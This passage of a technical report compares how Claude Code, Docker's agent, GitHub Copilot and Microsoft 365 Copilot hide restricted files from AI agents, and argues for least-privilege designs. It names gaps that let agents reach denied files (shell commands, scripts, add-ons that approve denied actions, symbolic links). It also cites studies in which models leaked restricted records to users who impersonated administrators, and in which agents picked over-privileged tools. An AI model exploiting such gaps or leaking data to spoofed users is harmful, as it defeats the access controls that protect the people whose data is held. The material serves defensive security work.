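Since version 2.1.290, a deny rule can also hide names. When a user adds a folder to a request by typing "@" and its name, the listing the model receives leaves out any file or folder that a deny rule covers. Anthropic describes this only for folders that the user mentions. It doesn't promise the same when the agent lists a folder with an ordinary system command, and Claude Code runs the standard listing command without asking the user. It is therefore safer to assume that the agent can see a denied item's name.

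If a user pastes the path of an image that a rule covers, Claude Code doesn't attach the image, but the path can remain in the request as text. A path ending in "leeds-closure-map.png" would still reveal the main point, a closure in Leeds.

Users can also easily write a rule that doesn't work. A .claudeignore file has no effect in Claude Code, although its name suggests that it works like Docker's .dockerignore. Claude Code also accepts a rule that forbids its search tool from using a certain folder, but doesn't apply that rule to searches. To block searches of the folder, the user has to write a rule against reading it.

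Administrators can use GitHub Copilot's content exclusion setting to choose files that Copilot should ignore. According to GitHub's documentation from August 2026, Copilot makes no suggestions inside an excluded file, doesn't use its content to answer questions in the chat, and doesn't review it. A separate GitHub guide, *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*, adds that the chat doesn't list an excluded file among its references. Neither page states that the file's name is hidden from an agent that lists the folder.

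### What a refusal reveals

Docker's file tools refuse to write to a protected path even if no file exists there yet. This prevents the name collision that can otherwise reveal a hidden file. If the list contains the pattern "*.key", the agent gets a refusal when it tries to create "leeds.key", whether or not someone already has a file with that name. Claude Code's rules against reading also block its main editing tools from creating a file at the same path. (They don't cover its tool for editing notebooks, a file format that mixes code with text, so a user needs a second rule for that.)

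As with a file server, a broad rule reveals less than a narrow one. If the list of denied files contains only "Downsizing plan Leeds Q3.docx", a refusal singles out Leeds, while the pattern "Downsizing plan*" produces the same refusal for every site.

The list of exclusions can also reveal what is being hidden. Docker's file tools hide .agentsignore from the agent as long as it contains at least one working pattern. A file with no patterns stays visible, but it names no denied items. On GitHub, administrators enter exclusions in the website's settings, so the project folder contains no list.

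Claude Code stores its rules in settings files, and a team can share a settings file by keeping it in the project. The agent can normally read project files without asking, so it can presumably read the rules too, unless another rule prevents it. Writing the downsizing plan's full title into that file therefore carries the same risk as writing it into a prompt.

A person can also disclose something when refusing a request. When a user answers "No" to a permission request in Claude Code, they can add a comment, which Claude Code passes to the model as the reason. A comment such as "Not that one, it's the Leeds closure" would put the secret into the model's context. If the user mentions a denied file with "@", Claude Code leaves the file out of the conversation without a refusal.

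### Routes the rules do not cover

Docker warns that .agentsignore "is not a sandbox", since it controls only the agent's file tools. If the agent can run system commands or use other tools that read the disk on their own, it can still open the listed files. Docker calls the list a strong default for keeping files out of the agent's view, but not a barrier against an agent that is trying to reach them. To block such an agent, Docker tells users to restrict system commands or run the agent in a sandbox.

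Anthropic similarly warns that Claude Code's file rules don't block scripts that open files themselves or commands that search a whole folder without naming the files in it. Here, too, only the sandbox blocks these reads.

Users can also install "mods", add-ons that extend Claude Code, and some of these can approve an action that a deny rule would refuse. By default, mods can't do this if a company manages the computer's Claude Code settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

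The products also differ in how they handle symbolic links, which are shortcuts that make a file available under a second name. Docker's file tools find the file a path leads to before they check the list. Claude Code refuses a read if either the shortcut or the real file matches a deny rule. In August 2026, GitHub's exclusions didn't apply to symbolic links or to projects on a remote drive.

GitHub's documentation says that a code editor may also pass Copilot information about an excluded file, which no file permission would prevent. The editor analyses the whole project so that it can, for example, show how a name is defined in another file when the programmer points at it. Suppose a company's payroll program has an excluded file that defines a function called "leeds_redundancy_cost", which takes a number of employees and a leaving date. Copilot wouldn't see the calculation or the amounts,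 but the function's name and inputs would reveal what the company was working on. Copilot can receive build settings, which control how the editor assembles the program, in the same way.

The list of Copilot modes that content exclusion doesn't cover has changed quickly. GitHub (2024) made content exclusion generally available in code editors in November 2024, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. A reply on Microsoft Tech Community, posted by March 2026, warned that Copilot's command-line version and Agent mode, which could open files and run commands, did not enforce exclusions. It advised companies to assume that an agent could read whatever the programmer could, and to keep sensitive data out of the working folder. GitHub's documentation still listed both as unsupported in August, along with Edit mode.

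GitHub closed part of this gap on 2 September 2026, when *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that the Copilot app and command-line version now respected exclusions. The announcement didn't mention Agent mode in code editors.

That mode may have gained the same protection since then. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that, by late October, agents in Microsoft's code editor ran by default on the same software as the command-line version. But this doesn't prove that the editor applies the exclusions, and some companies were still using the older software in November. GitHub's announcement also doesn't cover Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which users can choose inside the editor.

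To test an exclusion in Copilot's chat, GitHub recommends attaching an excluded file and asking Copilot to explain it. The same request in Agent mode would show an administrator whether the agent can use the content. The administrator should reload the editor first, because a new exclusion can otherwise take up to 30 minutes to take effect there.

### The four products compared

For a file like the downsizing plan, whose title is the secret, Docker's list hides the name best if the agent has only the file tools. Microsoft's label settings protect the text but usually leave the title searchable, so to hide the title the company would have to keep the plan on a site that users can't enter or that Copilot can't search. GitHub's exclusions are meant for source code, where the content usually matters more than the name.

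These descriptions come mainly from the vendors, who explain how their products should behave. A company can check the listings and refusals with the two-copy folder test.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Code | Docker's agent | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | April to June 2026; tests from late 2024 | November 2026 | November 2026 | August and September 2026 |
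| Is the name listed? | Yes, with a link, if the user may view the file; no with Double Key Encryption | Not in folders the user mentions with "@"; possibly elsewhere | Not by the file tools | No promise to hide it |
| Is the file searchable? | Yes, by title, unless the company blocks its site | The search tools try to skip it | Not with the file tools | Chat answers don't use its content; no promise about its name |
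| What does a refusal say? | That the file is protected | The tool call fails; a file mentioned with "@" is left out | The tools refuse, whether or not the file exists | The chat answers without the file and doesn't list it as a reference |
| Which routes are not covered? | Meeting dates and recipients, replies in shared channels, some encrypted files and browser tabs | Scripts that open files and commands that search whole folders, unless the sandbox is on | System commands and other tools that read the disk | Definitions supplied by the editor, symbolic links and remote drives; Agent mode in editors unconfirmed |

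## How does least privilege reduce what there is to infer?

Least privilege starts with no access and adds what the task needs, whereas most of these products start with everything the user can reach and then remove items. Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), wanted every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had explicitly granted it. According to the paper, programming agents usually do the opposite, because an installed agent inherits its operator's access to files, passwords and the network.

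Narrowing an agent's access removes clues as well as names, because the agent can't infer anything from sources it can't read. Redacting the folder listing still leaves the calendar, the budget sheet and the lease memo readable, and together these revealed almost as much about Leeds as the plan's title.

### Listing, metadata and content

A company can grant separate permissions to see a file's name in a list, read its other metadata, and read its content. Many systems combine these permissions, so a person with a "viewer" role in a folder typically gets all three for every file in it.

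Tasks rarely need access to all three of file names, dates and content. An agent summarising a report it has been given needs the content but has no reason to list the folder. An agent finding old files to delete needs names and dates but no content.

With redaction, the server starts with twelve files and has to remove two from every listing, search result and error message. If a developer overlooks one of these, the agent sees the Leeds title, and probably nobody notices. With least privilege, the agent gets only the files it is granted. If someone forgets a file, the agent lacks something it needs, and the analyst soon complains.

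### Combining the agent's permissions with the user's

An agent often works with its user's account or with one broad account for the whole company. A company can instead make the agent its own principal, with its own permissions. OpenFGA, an open-source system for managing permissions, recommends this where agents need different permissions, because the company can then limit or withdraw each agent's access separately.

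When the agent acts for someone, the server should allow only what both of them may do, the intersection of their rights. Suppose the finance director also uses the agent, so its account can read all twelve files in the folder, but it has no access to calendars. When the agent works for the analyst, it loses the downsizing plan and the board minutes because the analyst can't read them, which leaves ten files. It can't use the analyst's calendar access either, because its own account has none. The server must apply the same intersection to listings. If it lists files by the agent's rights and checks the analyst's rights only when the agent opens one, the Leeds title appears again.

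*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a system for programming assistants that combines the rules for delegating work with the permissions that the company's document and code systems already have, then checks whether a particular agent may view a particular resource. A planning agent can also pass a narrower set of permissions to each of its helpers. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that one policy for a whole task can't give two agents different authority. For example, a helper that reads suppliers' invoices, which might contain planted instructions, doesn't need access to the budget.

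### Permissions for one task

The intersection still covers everything that the agent and the analyst may ever need. Suppose today's task is to add up each site's travel spending from April to June, and the budget sheet contains all the figures. The company could give the agent access to only that file and end the access when the task ends, so the agent would never see the lease memo.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) goes further and grants access for single steps. In its example, a programming agent has to change a setting in two files. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, gets access to the second only for the step that needs it, and loses that access afterwards. If it asks for a plausible-looking note about packaging, the system refuses because the note is outside the task. The agent can request access that the task's rules already provide for, but it can't create new permissions.

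Expiry also prevents comparisons over time. An agent with permanent access could check the budget sheet every week and notice that the Leeds line disappeared in mid-May, while an agent whose access ended in April couldn't. But what an agent has already read can stay in its context or stored memory after its access expires, so the company should start each task with an empty context.

A simple way to narrow access is to put the files for one task in a separate folder and make only that folder visible to the agent. In Claude Code, the agent's working directory starts as the folder where the user launches the program. Its settings can make the file tools refuse all paths outside the working directories, but stopping scripts from reaching those paths still requires the sandbox. If the folder holds only the budget sheet, it contains no hidden files that could affect a count, a page break or a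 file name.

The company must choose which files to give an agent based on what the task requires, not on which files contain the secret. If an agent normally receives eight site budgets and one morning receives only seven, it can work out from the missing one where to look.

### References instead of folders

An agent that knows a folder's path can add likely names to it and try each one. A capability prevents this, because it is a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it, and the agent can't create one itself. The company's software could give the agent a long random code for the budget sheet and a reading tool that accepts only such codes, with no command for listing the folder. The agent can't use the 160 likely names for the downsizing plan, because the tool doesn't accept names. Planted instructions to open the plan fail for the same reason.

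The holder of a capability can also pass on a weaker version, such as one that allows reading but not editing. But if a code works for anyone who has it, anyone who reads a document containing it gains access. The server can prevent this by tying each code to one agent and one task.

The main drawback of capabilities is that the agent can't discover a useful file that nobody thought to give it. Capabilities therefore suit a monthly spending summary much better than an open question such as "Why are our costs rising?"

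### Separate indexes and single fields

If the company builds a search index only from finance files, the downsizing plan can't affect its counts, scores or suggestions. An index for each employee would be wasteful, but a few department indexes might be enough. This works best where permissions follow departments, because a file that two groups share has to go into both indexes. The agent can still find the budget sheet and the memo, so the clues in them remain.

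The narrowest design returns a value instead of a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which inputs the agent may use, how much data comes back, and how much authority a second agent receives. A service for travel spending could limit the inputs and the data. The agent would send a site's name and receive its total for April to June, without seeing that the Leeds budget stops after September.

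If the service also accepted requests for October, the missing figure for Leeds would reveal the same gap as the budget sheet does. A single field can also be the secret, like the October headcount that the budget template required.

The table applies these designs to the travel task. It uses the earlier likelihood ratios and treats the clues as independent.

| Design | What the agent can read | Clues it can find | Chance that Leeds will close |
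|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's permissions, denied names omitted | Ten files and the calendar | Calendar, budget sheet, memo | 93% |
| Intersection with the agent's own rights | Ten files | Budget sheet, memo | 56% |
| The same rights with a separate finance index | Ten files | Budget sheet, memo | 56% |
| Permission for one task, a task folder or one reference | Budget sheet | Budget sheet | 20% |
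| Service for April to June totals | Eight totals | None | 1.25% |

### Tool lists

A list of tools is also a listing, and each entry in MCP has a name, a description and a definition of the tool's inputs. A tool called "estimate_redundancy_cost" shows that HR has a system for planning redundancies. If its only permitted value for "site" is "Leeds", the entry reveals nearly as much as the plan's title. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems grant access once per session and write every tool from the connected servers into the prompt.

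A gateway can filter the list of tools for each caller and check permission again when a call arrives, as Uppala's does. OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers* explains how to do this with two operations. ListObjects returns all the tools a user may call, and Check returns whether the user may call a specific tool. Both use records that link users to groups, groups to roles, and roles to tools. In the guide's example, Anne, a manager, and Beth, who works in marketing, may call all four tools. Carl, who belongs to no group, may call only the one that gives the date and time. When Carl connects, the server uses ListObjects to find that tool and shows him only that one.

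The list is only text, so filtering it doesn't block calls to hidden tools. If the server doesn't run Check, any agent that knows a hidden tool's name can call it. Permissions can also change after the server sends the list. In the guide, Carl gets access to a second tool from 10:00 to 11:00. Check allows a call at 10:30 and refuses one at 11:30, even if the tool's name is still in the agent's context. Running Check without filtering the list would keep the tools secure but show everyone their names.

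Some tools need another check inside them. Anne and Beth can both call the tool that fetches documents, but the server returns private documents only to Anne. These examples check the user's rights, so a company that wants to allow only what both the user and the agent may access has to check the agent's rights as well.

In Claude Code, denying a whole tool removes it from the model's context, and one rule can remove every tool from an MCP server. If the user adds such a rule during a session, the model can no longer call the tools but may already have seen their descriptions. According to GitHub, excluding tools from the command-line version of Copilot can also keep the model from wasting interactions on calls that will be denied.

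### Asking the model to respect access rights

Some researchers give the model access to restricted data and try to make it enforce each user's access rights. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) argue that filtering out whole documents is too crude because many files mix confidential and harmless information.

Seven models received three sets of 3,500 questions about an invented company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained two access rules and the records of six employees, the one the question was about and five others. Users could see all their own data, but they could see someone else's only if they worked in HR or supervised that person.

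| Model | Authorised requests answered correctly | Unauthorised requests refused correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-Qwen 32B | 95% | 35% |
| Phi-4 | 84% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 10% |

The researchers counted invented data and badly formatted answers as failed refusals, so not every failure was a leak. GPT-4o mini often failed in these ways. But Grok-2 made such errors in only 0.2% of all its answers, so it must have disclosed the data in response to about a third of unauthorised requests. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.3 did so for about three quarters.

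All seven models did fairly badly when users lied about who they were and imitated the format of the system's instructions. GPT-4o mini did best, with 51% of its responses correct, compared with 14% for R1-Qwen and 4% for Llama 3.2. All these models are old, and newer ones may follow the rules better. Fazlija and colleagues concede that ordinary database controls could protect a simple table like theirs, and they recommend using a model's judgement only in addition to access controls.

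Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, change the model's internal calculations instead of relying on its obedience. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, while it processes it. The method has three steps:

1. Compare the hidden states when the prompt states a user's permissions with those when it doesn't.
2. Learn the few directions in which permissions make the most difference. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions captured 80% of the variation.
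3. Train a small adjustment along these directions for each set of permissions, and apply it while the model writes its answer.

The researchers tested this with questions about hospital documents with restricted fields. They counted how often an answer disclosed something the user was not permitted to see.

| Method | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
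| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT, better version | 0.0% | 2.5% |

With PERMIT, Llama's answers were about as complete and accurate as with rules in the prompt. When users tried to trick Llama, for example by pretending to be administrators, leakage was 14.0% with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT.

These are good results for records that a model needs in full. But both models are small, each set of permissions needs its own training, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They present PERMIT as a way to strengthen access control, not replace it. The tests measured only what answers disclosed, so they don't show whether a reader could infer a restricted fact from an answer that left it out. The travel task doesn't require the downsizing plan, so there is no reason to take that risk by putting the plan in the model's context.

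### How much access do agents have, and how much do they need?

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured what three programming agents could do under 13 configurations. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project, and worked out who would have to act together to cause each one.

In the mode that asks the user for approval, OpenAI's Codex could achieve 597 of the outcomes, 318 of them alone and 279 only with the user's involvement. In Full Access mode, it could achieve all 599 alone. The approval mode therefore hardly reduces what the agent can achieve, but it makes almost half the outcomes depend on the user.

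A mode that sounds restrictive may not reduce what an agent can do. OpenCode's Plan mode limits the main agent's editing tools, but the agent could still run system commands, so it could reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes system commands, which cut the outcomes the agent could reach from 552 to 76. OpenCode's Explore helper agent is meant for looking through code, yet it could reach all 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini's Investigator helper could reach only outcomes that involve reading, about 12% of the total.

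The count treats every outcome as equally important and covers what an agent could do, not what it is likely to do. It also doesn't show how much access ordinary tasks need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites evidence that accounts often have far too much access. In one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Agents also tend to choose tools with more privilege than necessary. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases.

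*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether a programming agent needs a permission. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then again with one removed. If the result still passes the functional tests, the removed permission was unnecessary.

This works less well when one permission can replace another. Suppose the agent could take the travel figures from either the budget sheet or a list of expense claims. The task would still succeed if either one were removed, but would fail if both were. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and rejects the usual assumption that each task has a single smallest set of permissions. Ranking permissions by level doesn't settle which to choose, because permissions at the same level can differ widely in how much they reach. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 11 endpoints (operations that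 a service offers) and another that reaches 355.

The two files are equally small grants for the analyst's agent, but they reveal different amounts. The budget sheet raises the agent's estimate of the chance of a Leeds closure to 20%, while the expense claims for April to June leave it at 1.25%. A company that wants to limit inference should therefore choose the minimal grant from which the agent could learn the least.

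### What narrower access costs

Restrictions make some tasks fail. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, gave 12 programming agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under policies like those of large organisations. The strictest policy limited network access, made most folders read-only and took away administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

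Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, and its cost rose by 21%. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for 15 of the 18 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, which could explain up to 7.9 points of each agent's loss. Each agent tried each task only three times per policy, so small differences between agents mean little.

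The extra failures were mostly wrong solutions and runs that ran out of time, not early stops. The agents didn't know about the policy and saw only the errors it caused. Telling them the limits in advance might reduce wasted effort, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't restrict which files agents could read, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of hiding documents. Cheong and colleagues' missing-field tests suggest another drawback, since an agent without a figure it needs may search more widely or invent one.

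More restrictions also mean more permission requests. In its default mode, Gemini CLI needed the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes it could reach. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most such requests, so a long series of them may add delay without much protection.

Someone also has to decide what each task needs, and agents aren't reliable judges of this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes the AuthBench benchmark, in which programming agents often left out necessary permissions, and another test in which models gave their helpers too much access to the workspace. A user's request isn't a perfect guide either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task's boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

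*PRISM* automates the decision about what access to give an agent. It learns a set of roles from earlier tasks and chooses one based on the task description before the agent starts. Because the choice doesn't depend on the documents, planted text in them can't widen the agent's access. The roles granted 78% less authority than full access, and a measure of the damage a hijacked agent could do fell from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of the tasks, though some of the failures would presumably have happened with full access too.

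For routine work, a company can write one set of permissions and reuse it. The travel summary needs the same few figures every quarter, so somebody only has to choose them once. An assistant that answers any question about the business needs much wider access, so the company will still depend on redaction for that assistant.
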